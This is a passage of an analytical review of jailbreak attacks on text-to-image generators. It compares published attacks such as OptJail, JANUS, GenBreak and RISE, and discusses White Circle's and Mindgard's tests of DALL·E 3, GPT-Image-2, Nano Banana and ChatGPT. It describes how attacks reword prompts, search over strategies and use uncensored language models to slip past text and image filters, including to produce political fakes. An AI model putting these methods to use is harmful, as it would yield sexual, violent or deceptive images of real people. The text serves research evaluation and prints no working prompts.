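| Wang and colleagues | Automatic detectors | Not required | 1 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Judge model | Forbidden element only | 2 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Judge model | Part of the judge's verdict | 1 or 4 |

None of these success rates corresponds to the 20 in the invented example, which requires people to confirm the harm and the picture to match the target. For others to compare a result with their own, a study needs to state:

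- the target prompts, and how many of them succeed unmodified with the same number of tries;
- the generator and filters, with their versions and cut-offs, and whether the attacker tuned the prompts on them;
- how many of all the target prompts reach each of the five stages, including the blocked ones in the total;
- the number of pictures per prompt and the query budget, including queries spent on failures;
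- the judge's error rates for each attack and system, based on a human check that includes pictures the judge called harmless;
- the fidelity measure and threshold, and which pictures any average covers.

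## What do side-by-side comparisons show about the trade-off?

Researchers can observe a trade-off between attacks only if they run several on the same prompts, generator and filters. Chen and colleagues tested OptJail and six earlier attacks this way, using the 200 mostly sexual target prompts mentioned above, FLUX.1-schnell as the generator, ShieldLM as the text filter and InternVL2-2B as the image filter. One of the six, QF-PGD, is a 2023 method that makes small changes to a prompt without querying the service.

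| Attack | Passed text filter | CLIP score | Position on fidelity scale | Passed image filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | 20.5% | 0.2792 | 89% | 58.5% |
| QF-PGD | 12.5% | 0.2758 | 84% | 46.5% |
| JailFuzzer | 73.5% | 0.2701 | 77% | 56.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 8.9% | 0.2625 | 67% | 52.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 26.0% | 0.2285 | 23% | 59.0% |
| DACA | 79.2% | 0.2283 | 22% | 58.3% |
| OptJail | 99.0% | 0.2762 | 85% | 75.5% |

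The fidelity scale worked out earlier runs from a floor of 0.211 to a ceiling of 0.288. PGJ's pictures come closest to the ceiling, but ShieldLM blocked four-fifths of its prompts. Most of DACA's prompts passed, but its pictures score near the floor.

### The Pareto frontier

One attack dominates another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. An attacker has to give up some evasion or fidelity only when moving between attacks on the frontier.

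Without OptJail, the frontier consists of PGJ, JailFuzzer and DACA. Switching from PGJ to JailFuzzer raises the bypass rate by 53 percentage points and lowers the CLIP score by 0.0091. Switching from JailFuzzer to DACA raises the bypass rate by only 5.7 more points and lowers the CLIP score by another 0.0418, about 82% of the total fidelity loss between PGJ and DACA.

The other three attacks are weaker on both measures. PGJ beats QF-PGD, and JailFuzzer beats both MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt. JailFuzzer's results show that an attack can preserve meaning as well as SneakyPrompt does without having its low bypass rate, though Chen and colleagues cite SneakyPrompt as an example of the trade-off because it preserved meaning better than DACA but rarely passed the filter.

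OptJail dominates every attack except PGJ, so only these two are on the frontier. OptJail's bypass rate is 78.5 points higher than PGJ's, while its CLIP score is 0.0030 lower, or about 4% of the fidelity scale. A rank correlation of −1 between the two measures would mean they order the attacks in exactly opposite ways, and 0 would mean the orders are unrelated. The correlation is −0.49 for the six earlier attacks and −0.07 when OptJail is added. With so few attacks, neither figure differs reliably from zero, but the change shows how much the apparent trade-off depends on which attacks are included.

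DACA's place on the earlier frontier is also doubtful. According to a caption in the paper, its sample had only 24 prompts, which fits the reported bypass rates of 79.2% (19 of 24) and, for the image filter, 58.3% (14 of 24). The 95% confidence interval for 19 of 24 runs from about 60% to 91%, which includes JailFuzzer's 73.5%. If DACA's true rate were below JailFuzzer's, DACA would drop off the frontier, and the conflict among the earlier attacks would shrink to the 0.0091 difference between PGJ and JailFuzzer.

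### Which words an attack changes

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each attack altered the prompts. One of their measures was word overlap, the number of words that two prompts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(*t*, *p*) = |W(*t*) ∩ W(*p*)| / |W(*t*) ∪ W(*p*)|,

where W is the set of words in a prompt. PGJ and QF-PGD changed the least, with average overlaps between 0.78 and 0.89. They left most of the explicit words in place, which explains both their high fidelity and their low bypass rates. MMA-Diffusion replaced nearly everything, with an overlap of 0.004, and lost most of the meaning.

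JailFuzzer and OptJail are exceptions to the pattern in these results, in which greater changes to the prompt come with lower fidelity. Their overlaps were only 0.12 and 0.23, yet their CLIP scores stayed close to those of PGJ and QF-PGD. Which words an attacker changes matters more than how many. If an attacker rewrites "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa" as "a chestnut dog dozing on a crimson couch", most of the words change, but the filter still detects a dog. Chen and colleagues counted explicit words with a 48-word list and found that OptJail had removed 75% of them, compared with 28% for JailFuzzer.

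More explicit targets were barely harder for OptJail to reword, with a correlation of 0.095 between a target's explicitness and the number of steps needed. This is some evidence against the idea that the most plainly forbidden requests always lose the most semantic fidelity, although it comes from one attack and mostly one kind of content.

### How the filter changes the price

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other text filters. Against a keyword list, every attack passed at least 70% of the time. PGJ, which produced the most faithful pictures, passed 86.5% of the time, and SneakyPrompt, which ShieldLM had almost always blocked, passed 97.0%. DACA also passed 97.0% of the time but produced much worse pictures than SneakyPrompt, so it was no longer on the frontier.

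The last two columns of the table below give the highest CLIP score among attacks that passed the text filter at least 70% of the time. The 70% threshold is arbitrary, but it lets readers compare how much semantic fidelity an attacker loses in passing each filter reliably.

| Text filter | Frontier without OptJail | Frontier with OptJail | Best score at 70%, without OptJail | Best score at 70%, with OptJail |
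|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | PGJ, SneakyPrompt | PGJ, OptJail | 0.2792 | 0.2792 |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | PGJ, JailFuzzer | PGJ, OptJail, JailFuzzer | 0.2701 | 0.2778 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PGJ, JailFuzzer | PGJ, OptJail | 0.2701 | 0.2750 |
| ShieldLM | PGJ, JailFuzzer, DACA | PGJ, OptJail | 0.2701 | 0.2762 |
| GPT-4.1 | PGJ, JailFuzzer | PGJ, OptJail | 0.2588 | 0.2735 |
| Trained classifier for sexual content | PGJ, JailFuzzer, SneakyPrompt, DACA | PGJ, OptJail | None | None |

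An attacker can reliably pass the keyword list without losing fidelity. If only the earlier attacks are available, reliably passing the next three filters lowers fidelity by 0.0091, and passing GPT-4.1 lowers it by 0.0204. OptJail reduces these losses to between 0.0014 and 0.0057. Evading the stronger filters does therefore reduce fidelity more, but much of the loss with the earlier attacks came from those attacks' own limitations.

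The trade-off was most consistent against the trained classifier for sexual content. The bypass rate rose from 10.0% for PGJ, through JailFuzzer and SneakyPrompt, to 28.5% for DACA, and the CLIP score fell at every step. Even OptJail passed only 31.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the filter being too strict, since it also flagged 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions.

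OptJail's CLIP score was slightly lower against the three LLM-based filters (0.2735 to 0.2762) than against the other three (0.2770 to 0.2784). This could mean that a small trade-off remains, but the differences are too small to rely on. When Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with five random seeds, the average score against the keyword list was 0.2762, the same as against ShieldLM. Against the trained classifier it was 0.2678, well below the 0.2770 in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

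### Feedback and the trade-off inside OptJail

The tests of partial versions of OptJail, described earlier, show that the trade-off occurs in some versions of the attack but not in others. In the simplest version, a language model rewrote each prompt once, which got 29.5% of prompts past ShieldLM with a CLIP score of 0.2579. Repeated rewriting without feedback got more prompts past the filter but reduced fidelity, as measured by the CLIP score, and took an average of 22.4 queries per success.

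Feedback from the text filter improved both evasion and fidelity. The fidelity signal then raised the CLIP score by 0.0203, more than ten times the usual variation between random seeds. The text bypass rate fell by seven prompts out of 200, but chance could easily produce a drop that small, so this step is weak evidence of a trade-off. Learning from failed attempts more than reversed the drop and cut the average number of queries from 11.3 to 8.5.

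The last component, aimed at the image filter, reduced fidelity somewhat. In a separate test on 20 prompts, fixed versions lowered the score by between 4.5% and 8.8%. The adaptive version in the complete attack lowered it by only 1.7%, so better search reduced this loss too.

### The mismatch in the main table

In the main comparison, OptJail had a 75.5% pass rate on the image filter and a CLIP score of 0.2762. None of the partial versions tested achieved both results.

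| Version of OptJail | Passed text filter | Passed image filter | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image component | 99.0% | 59.0% | 0.2762 |
| With the image component | 99.0% | 75.5% | 0.2715 |
| As published in the main comparison | 99.0% | 75.5% | 0.2762 |

The published row appears to combine the fidelity of one version with the image pass rate of the other. Correcting it shrinks the margins but leaves the frontier for text bypass and fidelity unchanged, because both versions still dominate JailFuzzer and neither dominates PGJ. The higher-fidelity version passes the image filter no more often than MMA-Diffusion and only half a point more often than PGJ. The version that passes more often leads JailFuzzer by just 0.0014 in CLIP score, about as much as OptJail's score varies between seeds.

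If the image pass rate counts as a third measure, both versions of OptJail join PGJ on the frontier. One version's image pass rate is 16.5 points higher than the other's, but its CLIP score is 0.0047 lower. OptJail therefore nearly removes the trade-off between semantic fidelity and evading the text filter, while a small trade-off remains for the image filter.

The same mix-up may affect a larger test, in which Chen and colleagues ran OptJail on 2,000 prompts covering more kinds of forbidden content. The text bypass rate was again 99.0%, the image pass rate was 69.5% and the CLIP score was 0.2708. They compare that score with 0.2762 and attribute the drop to the greater variety of prompts. If the larger test used the complete attack, as its image pass rate suggests, the score should be compared with 0.2715 instead, and fidelity hardly changed.

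### Did OptJail overcome the trade-off?

Chen and colleagues say that learning from failures "resolves" the trade-off that the fidelity signal introduced. The evidence for this is fairly good for ShieldLM and this set of prompts. Because OptJail accepts only prompts whose pictures reach a set CLIP score, the 99.0% approximates a joint rate for evasion and fidelity, although Chen and colleagues use the same score to guide the attack and to evaluate it.

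The comparison with other attacks is less reliable because Chen and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. Researchers usually know their own method best and have little incentive to get the most out of its competitors. The results also show signs of uneven treatment. Chen and colleagues say they tuned OptJail, SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer separately against each text filter, yet JailFuzzer has the same CLIP score, 0.2701, on five of the six filters. SneakyPrompt's 8.9% isn't a whole number of prompts out of 200, so some of its prompts may be missing.

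The main comparison may understate how well OptJail can bypass some filters. Its bypass rates there are identical to those from another test, in which Chen and colleagues tuned the prompts on ShieldLM and reused them against the other filters. When they tuned the prompts on DeepSeek-V3 instead, 87.5% passed that filter, compared with 83.5% in the main comparison.

PGJ's position on the frontier depends on a questionable CLIP score. The paper defines the score as an average over successful prompts, but it is 0.2792 for all six text filters, even though the number of prompts that passed ranged from 20 to 173. The average must cover the same pictures each time, probably all 200, so it is a poor measure of the 41 prompts that passed ShieldLM. If PGJ's plainest rewordings were both the most faithful and the most likely to be refused, the pictures an attacker would receive scored below 0.2792.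 A drop of just over 0.003 would put PGJ behind OptJail and leave only one attack on the frontier.

The JailbreakDiffBench comparison offers a partial outside check, since Jin and colleagues didn't enter an attack of their own. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three of the five attacks form a frontier along which fidelity falls as evasion rises. DACA passed the filters most often and produced the fewest matching images, PGJ was in the middle, and MMA-Diffusion passed least often and produced the most. But MMA-Diffusion's result is based on very few prompts, and the attack was among the least faithful in the OptJail comparison. In both studies, earlier attacks tended to do well on only one measure, but the studies differ on which attacks preserved fidelity.

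The OptJail comparison also covers mainly sexual content. Chen and colleagues show examples of violence and other categories but give no separate rates for them, and they didn't run the rival attacks on the larger set of prompts. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that most jailbreak studies test a few standard models under laboratory conditions.

### Limits on the joint rate

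The main table gives separate pass rates for the text filter and the image filter, whereas an attacker needs a prompt that passes both. If a share *a* of prompts passes the text filter, a share *b* of their pictures passes the image filter, and both shares cover the same prompts, the share that passes both must lie between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

The lower limit applies when the failures overlap as little as possible, and the upper limit when they overlap as much as possible. The range is 74.5% to 75.5% for OptJail, 37.5% to 58.3% for DACA, and 29.5% to 56.0% for JailFuzzer. The other four attacks can't exceed their text bypass rates, the highest of which is 26.0%.

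OptJail's lowest possible rate is therefore higher than any rival's highest possible rate. This lead holds whether or not the two filters make independent errors, so it is firmer than the lead in CLIP score. But it depends on the image component. Without that component, OptJail's range is 58.0% to 59.0%, which slightly overlaps DACA's.

These limits don't account for fidelity. DACA's low CLIP score suggests that many of its images lost their forbidden content. The averages in the table don't show how many prompts from OptJail or any other attack passed both filters and produced a faithful image.

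### JANUS

Zheng and colleagues compared their attack, JANUS, with five others on 200 target prompts written by real users, with ten adversarial versions of each. They used a trained text classifier and Stable Diffusion's image filter, and tested two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (SD 3.5) and the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They call QF-PGD "QFA".

| Attack | Passed text filter | CLIP score, SD 3.5 | CLIP score, SDXL | Overall success, SD 3.5 | Overall success, SDXL |
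|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 34.00% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 11.24% | 18.49% |
| QFA | 37.00% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 25.30% | 24.26% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 7.65% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 4.00% | 4.85% |
| PGJ | 32.75% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 17.15% | 19.95% |
| JANUS | 94.25% | 0.37 | 0.47 | 43.15% | 58.20% |

A prompt counts as an overall success if at least one of up to eight pictures passes the image filter and is flagged as forbidden by a separate detector. The fifth rival, MMP, got no prompts past the text filter. The CLIP scores can't be compared directly with OptJail's. They probably come from a different version or scaling of CLIP, because several are higher than the scores correct captions of ordinary photographs usually receive.

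JANUS leads on every measure in the table, so it is the only attack on the frontier. Without it, the frontier on SD 3.5 consists of QFA and SneakyPrompt, which differ by only 3 percentage points and 0.01 in CLIP score, so there is hardly a trade-off. PGJ and MMA-Diffusion are worse on both measures. This ranking conflicts with the OptJail study, where PGJ was the most faithful attack and SneakyPrompt was well behind it. PGJ depends on a language model to rewrite prompts, and Zheng and colleagues used a fairly small one, Llama 3.1 8B, which may have weakened the attack.

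The ranking by CLIP score also depends on the generator. The identical bypass rates suggest that each attack used the same prompts on both generators, yet SneakyPrompt had the highest CLIP score of the four rivals on SD 3.5 and the lowest on SDXL, while MMA-Diffusion rose from third to first. MMA-Diffusion's strings imitate the encodings of a CLIP text encoder. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it also did well, use only that kind of encoder, while SD 3.5 and FLUX also use T5. This may explain part of the change, but it can't explain all of it, because PGJ's fluent prompts gained almost as much.

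### One attack with an adjustable mix

The clearest evidence of a trade-off in the JANUS paper comes from varying one quantity within the attack. JANUS draws its prompts from a mixture of two distributions,

*P*(α) = α *N*ₜ + (1 − α) *N*_c,

where *N*ₜ stays close to the target prompt and *N*_c stays close to a clean copy without the explicit words. At α = 1 every prompt comes from the first distribution, and at α = 0 every prompt comes from the second.

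Zheng and colleagues ran the attack at several fixed values of α. Prompts often passed more easily at low values, but the pictures contained less forbidden content, while at high values the text filter blocked many more prompts. They describe the relationship as "almost linear". Because the prompts, filters and generator stayed the same, this result is easier to interpret than a comparison between attacks that differ in many ways. However, it measures how harmful the pictures are, not how closely they match the target.

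JANUS did better when it learned the mix, α, through trial and reward than with any fixed value tested. A single learned α would itself be a fixed mix, so its results should be close to those of neighbouring values. The advantage may therefore come from learning a different mix for each target prompt, or from the many candidates the attack tries while it learns. In either case, the extra search improves the attack without changing the filter or generator.

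Zheng and colleagues also prove that mixing preserves meaning, but the guarantee is weak. If prompts from the two distributions have average similarities *s*ₜ and *s*_c to the target prompt, the mixture has an average similarity of

α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*s*_c ≥ min(*s*ₜ, *s*_c).

On average, the mixture is therefore at least as good as the worse of its two ingredients. For the service that bans dogs, the clean copy describes something brown asleep on a red sofa. If that copy has low similarity to the target, the proof guarantees only low similarity for the mixture and does not ensure that the dog is kept. The proof also covers only the similarity between prompts, not between the resulting pictures.

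Another test removed parts of JANUS. On SD 3.5, a version with only one distribution passed the text filter slightly more often than the complete attack, at 97.00% against 94.25%, but its overall success rate was 26.87%, against 44.50% for the complete attack (43.15% in the main results). The complete attack's images also had a higher average score for forbidden content, 0.329 against 0.241. Ranking the two by text bypass rate alone would therefore put the weaker version first.

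The attacks also differ in speed. On SD 3.5, JANUS averaged 88 seconds per success, SneakyPrompt and QFA 82 each, and PGJ 54, while MMA-Diffusion needed about 26 minutes. If speed counts as a third measure, PGJ, QFA and SneakyPrompt return to the frontier, since each is faster than any attack that beats it on the other two.

### GenBreak

GenBreak, which Wang and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, divides earlier attacks into those that produce highly harmful images from prompts that filters easily detect and those that pass the filters but produce nothing seriously harmful. This matches the contrast between PGJ and DACA in the OptJail comparison, except that GenBreak mainly measures harm, not fidelity to a target.

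Wang and colleagues try to resolve the conflict in GenBreak by training a language model to write the prompts. They first train it on selected examples, then reward it for evasion and harmfulness together, using a substitute generator. OptJail and JANUS also use feedback on more than one aim, though OptJail gets its fidelity signal from CLIP and JANUS from the way it constructs its two distributions. The OptJail and GenBreak papers both describe earlier attacks as doing well on one aim at the expense of another. In the JANUS paper, Zheng and colleagues instead fault earlier attacks for optimising indirect substitutes for success or relying on costly language models. On the two open generators, the rival attacks trailed JANUS in both evasion and fidelity. All three papers report strong results from an attack that pursued several aims together.

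These results support the view that much of the trade-off, where researchers measured one, came from how earlier attacks searched. The evidence is weaker because none of the teams tested another's method. Zheng and colleagues cite GhostPrompt, apparently an earlier version of OptJail by the same researchers, but leave it out of their comparison. The OptJail comparison includes neither JANUS nor GenBreak, so the published results don't show which of the three loses the least fidelity.

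## What have tests of commercial systems found in 2025 and 2026?

Most attack results so far come from open generators with filters the researchers added themselves. A customer of a commercial service can't inspect its filters, and the company can change them without notice. The AI security company White Circle ran several published attacks on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and nearly all of them failed.

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle reported these tests in September 2026, in the paper that introduced their own attack, RISE. They first checked that their versions of three earlier attacks worked on open generators.

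| Attack | Success on an open generator, as first reported | Same, in White Circle's version | Success on DALL·E 3, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MacPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The researchers also got nothing from DALL·E 3 with JANUS or with GhostPrompt, the apparent forerunner of OptJail. These two results are weaker evidence because the team did not run GhostPrompt's full search and had to use substitute starting prompts for JANUS, as Zheng and colleagues had not released theirs. Chen and colleagues did get pictures from DALL·E 3 with OptJail's prompts, so the complete method may work better, or OpenAI may have tightened its filters between the two tests.

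Lenient judges inflated some earlier success rates on commercial systems. RPG-RT, an attack that trains a language model on the target's responses, had a published success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. When White Circle ran it, the attack's own detector, NudeNet, counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts, but a stricter judge accepted only 3 pictures from 990 calls. In a human-labelled set of DALL·E 3 pictures, NudeNet found 8% of the explicit ones. InternVL2, another common judge, found 79%, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged were explicit.

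A stricter filter can also stop an attack that works on a lax one. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two attacks on an open generator guarded by OpenAI's moderation tool, which they set to block only pictures that scored above 0.85 for sexual content. The attacks succeeded with 13.0% and 8.3% of pictures. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.05 and kept the same generator and tool, both rates fell to zero, because the attacks had learned to produce pictures that passed only the lax setting.

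### What RISE does and what it counts as success

RISE stands for "red-teaming via iterative strategy evolution", where red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. The attack searches for strategies, or general instructions for writing prompts. A language model writes a strategy, applies it to a described scene to produce a prompt, and submits the prompt three times. A judge model scores the pictures, and the language model uses the scores to revise the strategy. In a second stage, the attack applies the five best strategies to new scenes without revising them further.

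The language model is a public version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed. In remarks reported by the Argentine news site Infobae, White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, pointed out that an attacker doesn't need a frontier model to break a frontier model's defences. The search over strategies matters more than the choice of model. On an open generator with a strict filter, three other freely available models did nearly as well as Qwen, but searching directly over prompts instead of strategies cut the success rate from 3.67% to 0.9%.

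The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each picture from 0 to 1 against a written definition of the banned content, and a score of 0.7 or more counted as a success. To calibrate the judge, members of the research team labelled about 1,300 pictures as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit, and treated only the explicit ones as violations. For nudity on DALL·E 3, the judge flagged 70% of the explicit pictures, and 67% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.46 to 0.57).

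An attack in RISE can succeed without producing the intended scene. The judge receives the definition and the picture, but not a description of that scene. If the target scene for the dog-banning service were a brown dog on a red sofa, a picture of a black poodle on a beach would count as a success. In the earlier notation, the test requires T(*p*) = 1, I(M(*p*)) = 1 and H(M(*p*)) = 1, but sets no minimum for *f*(M(*p*), *t*).

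RISE can also change its targets, whereas the studies in the previous section gave each attack a fixed list. In its second stage, RISE generates new scenes based on which earlier ones scored well, so it can drift towards scenes that the service handles badly. Its success rates are therefore an upper limit on how often its prompts produced both a forbidden picture and the intended scene, and they don't measure an attacker's chance of getting one specific picture.

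### Results for nudity

The main comparison covers female nudity, which all the tested services ban and which annotators could label more consistently than other content. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, so the tests did not include refusals by a chat assistant. GPT-Image-2, tested at its default moderation setting, the stricter of two, is the generator behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, which was released on 21 April 2026 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The researchers tested Leonardo.ai, a smaller commercial service, only in the first stage.

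| System | Search, by judge | Search, confirmed by people | Best strategies, by judge | Best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | Not run | Not run |

Each figure is a share of prompts, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three pictures did. Human review lowered every rate, but by very different amounts. In the search stage, reviewers confirmed 44% of the successes identified by the judge on DALL·E 3 and 87% on Leonardo.ai. The judge's scores alone would have ranked DALL·E 3 slightly above Nano Banana 2 in that stage, but the confirmed rates put it slightly below.

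The confirmed rates may also be too low because the reviewers, like those for JailbreakDiffBench, seem to have checked only pictures that the judge had flagged. These reviewers also worked for the company whose attack they were evaluating and labelled pictures without a detailed rubric. Even so, their review lowered the rates for the best strategies by a third to a half.

The number of calls per success shows how much work a patient attacker would need. With three calls per prompt, an attacker who already has the five best strategies needs on average

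calls per successful prompt = 3 / success rate,

or about 23 for DALL·E 3, 32 for Nano Banana 2 and 92 for GPT-Image-2. Including the 2,500 calls spent on the search, GPT-Image-2 needed about 140 calls for each success. A program can make that many calls easily if the company doesn't suspend the account first.

*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (July 2026) reports a much higher figure for DALL·E 3. Rewriting prompts with a specially trained language model raised the chance of a sexual or nude picture from zero to over 50%. The paper also found that image classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures in its data. A broader definition of a forbidden picture or changes to DALL·E 3's filters between the tests could account for much of the gap between 50% and the earlier 13%. Both figures count pictures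 whether or not they match a target.

### Other kinds of banned content

GPT-Image-2's low attack success rate for nudity doesn't carry over to other content. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RISE on four more categories and estimated success rates by multiplying the judge's rate by its precision, the share of flagged pictures that people agreed were violations. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the judge's rate was 54.9% and its precision was 0.38, which gives an estimated success rate of 20.9%.

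| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (confirmed, best strategies) | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate or dehumanising content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

On GPT-Image-2, RISE succeeded more than nine times as often with hateful content as with nudity. The three systems have different weak points. Self-injury was the hardest category to attack on DALL·E 3 and by far the easiest on Nano Banana 2, although the researchers had to use a different language model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for self-injury and violence.

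These estimates are rougher than the nudity figures. Annotators often disagreed about DALL·E 3's pictures, with a kappa of only 0.24 for hate, and a single person labelled the hate and suicide samples from the two newer systems. Judging a picture as violent may depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood. But the differences between categories are large enough that a success rate for nudity is a poor guide to how well a service blocks other content, and most jailbreak studies test mainly sexual content.

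### Newer models did worse

OpenAI and Google released new image models after White Circle finished its original tests, and White Circle then attacked those too. The news site EURweb, citing Startup Fortune, reports an attack success rate of 20.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two versions of Images 2.5, the rate was 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2.

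If each retest used about 500 prompts, as the second stage of the original test did, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17% to 25% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7% to 12% for its predecessor. The intervals for OpenAI's two models would be about 6% to 10% and 2% to 5%. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain either increase. But the true uncertainty is larger, because prompts written from the same five strategies tend to succeed or fail together, and one run of the search may by chance find a better strategy than another.

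People confirmed the older figures in the comparison, but the judge model alone may have rated the new pictures. EURweb says only that the criteria were "calibrated against human reviewers", which could describe either method. If the judge model worked alone, the new figures should be compared with its earlier rates of 15.80% and 5.06%. Both newer models would still have done worse, but by factors of about 1.3 and 1.5 instead of more than 2.

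White Circle has suggested two reasons but tested neither. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report, the reasons are that more capable models are better at following unusual instructions and that the developers prioritized capability over safeguards.

The first reason fits the filter-generator discrepancy. A better generator can draw a dog from a more indirect description, so rewordings that used to resemble D in the worked example begin to work like E. If the text filter has not improved at the same rate, the same attack becomes more effective. On the second reason, OpenAI states that the safeguards for Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. The company is therefore less likely to have removed protections, but the additions may not have kept pace with the generator. Running the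 old and new generators behind the same filter would distinguish between the two explanations, but only the companies can do that.

The attack may also have improved. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that strategies found on one system can be used to start a search on another. If White Circle started the retests with strategies that had already worked on the older models, the newer models faced a stronger attack.

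Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly disputed the results. Watson reports that the companies did not initially answer questions about the results from the technology site Ars Technica. According to Infobae, White Circle told reporters that it had shared its findings with some AI companies through mutual contacts. White Circle has withheld the successful prompts and strategies but plans to release the attack's code.

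White Circle sells AI security, so it gains when safeguards look weak. Shilov wants governments to require independent testing, which would create more work for companies like his. These interests are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, especially the retests, whose details are known mainly from news reports. They are less of a reason to doubt the original paper, which is much more critical of other attacks' success rates than a company trying to alarm its customers would need to be.

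Alice, another security vendor, announced the results of a larger test in November 2026. It said it had tried 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image generators and that half of all outputs were unsafe. It also said that high refusal rates hid unsafe images. The 50% figure is hard to compare with White Circle's because it appears to be a share of the images returned, not of the prompts submitted. If a service refused 90% of prompts and returned unsafe images for half of the rest, 50% of its images would be unsafe, but only 5% of the prompts would have produced unsafe images.

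### Pictures of politicians

*PC^2* (January 2026) set a much stricter standard of fidelity because it concerns fabricated political images of real public figures. Such an image is useful as disinformation only if viewers recognise the person, so the attack has to preserve the person's identity.

The researchers used the generator gpt-image-1 through the ordinary web interfaces of three OpenAI chat models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes the test set as 240 prompts about 36 public figures, in scenes such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. None of the prompts passed when written in plain English. After rewording, up to 86% passed on one system, and 68% and 76% on the other two.

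The services blocked every unmodified prompt, so the rewording must account for all the successes, which makes these figures easier to interpret than many others. The quality of the rewording also mattered a great deal, since a version of the attack that made its main choice at random succeeded less than 32% of the time on every system.

Prompts built around a symbol succeeded more than 87% of the time on one system. Prompts built around an action or a statement succeeded less often, but still more than half the time on the most restrictive system. Success rates for prompts involving leaders of the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom were often above 80% on at least one system.

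The study with the stricter fidelity requirement still had the higher success rate, most likely because of how the services' filters work. Help Net Security reports that the controls worked well for sexual and violent pictures but often judged political risk from the names, symbols and relationships in the prompt. An attacker who leaves these out of the prompt can still get both the person and the symbol in the picture.

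Political fakes are also harder for an image filter to detect than nudity. A detector can learn to recognise nudity from what the picture shows, but to block a fake picture of a politician holding a flag, a filter has to identify the person and what the flag stands for, and determine that the scene is false. A faithful nude picture gives the filter more to detect, whereas each part of a faithful political fake may look harmless, so the attacker can keep the picture faithful with less risk of detection. One very strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt, but it also blocked ordinary political requests.

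The two studies differ in too many other ways to compare their rates directly. *PC^2* tested chat interfaces and an older generator, while RISE used developer interfaces and a fixed number of calls. Still, their results don't support the idea that requiring fidelity always makes a commercial service much harder to attack.

### Pictures that nobody specified

In June 2026 the British company Mindgard reported that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.4, had returned gory and sexualised pictures when given Mindgard's slightly altered version of a widely shared, humorous ChatGPT prompt. The prompt named no subject, so the case had no target. The BBC saw some of the pictures, which showed AI-generated adults, including injured or restrained women, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report.

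Without a target prompt *t*, there is no fidelity to measure and the attacker faces no trade-off. One explanation for the pictures is that a generator given no subject falls back on patterns in its training data. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, also attributed them to that data. This explanation is simpler than that of Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, who said the model had produced the pictures of "its own volition".

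The case was more a failure of the image filter than of the text filter, because a harmless prompt that could lead to almost any picture gives a text filter little to detect. The press accounts describe only individual pictures, so they don't show how often the image filter failed.

Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). An early attempt to block the prompt was easy to get round. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it combines automated systems with human review. The researchers found that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

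The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also gave a partial explanation, which was that ChatGPT had gone ahead with requests that lacked material it needed. According to the newspaper, the company was working on having ChatGPT ask the user for that material instead. This change would address the cause of this particular failure, whereas blocking one wording leaves the attacker free to try another.

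Mindgard had earlier found a way to make ChatGPT produce nude pictures of real people by putting their faces into generated images. That attack does depend on fidelity, because the harm comes from the person being recognisable. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture made by a different method. Like White Circle, Mindgard makes money by finding such weaknesses, but the BBC's reporters saw the pictures themselves and OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT had made them.

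### Why old results don't describe current services

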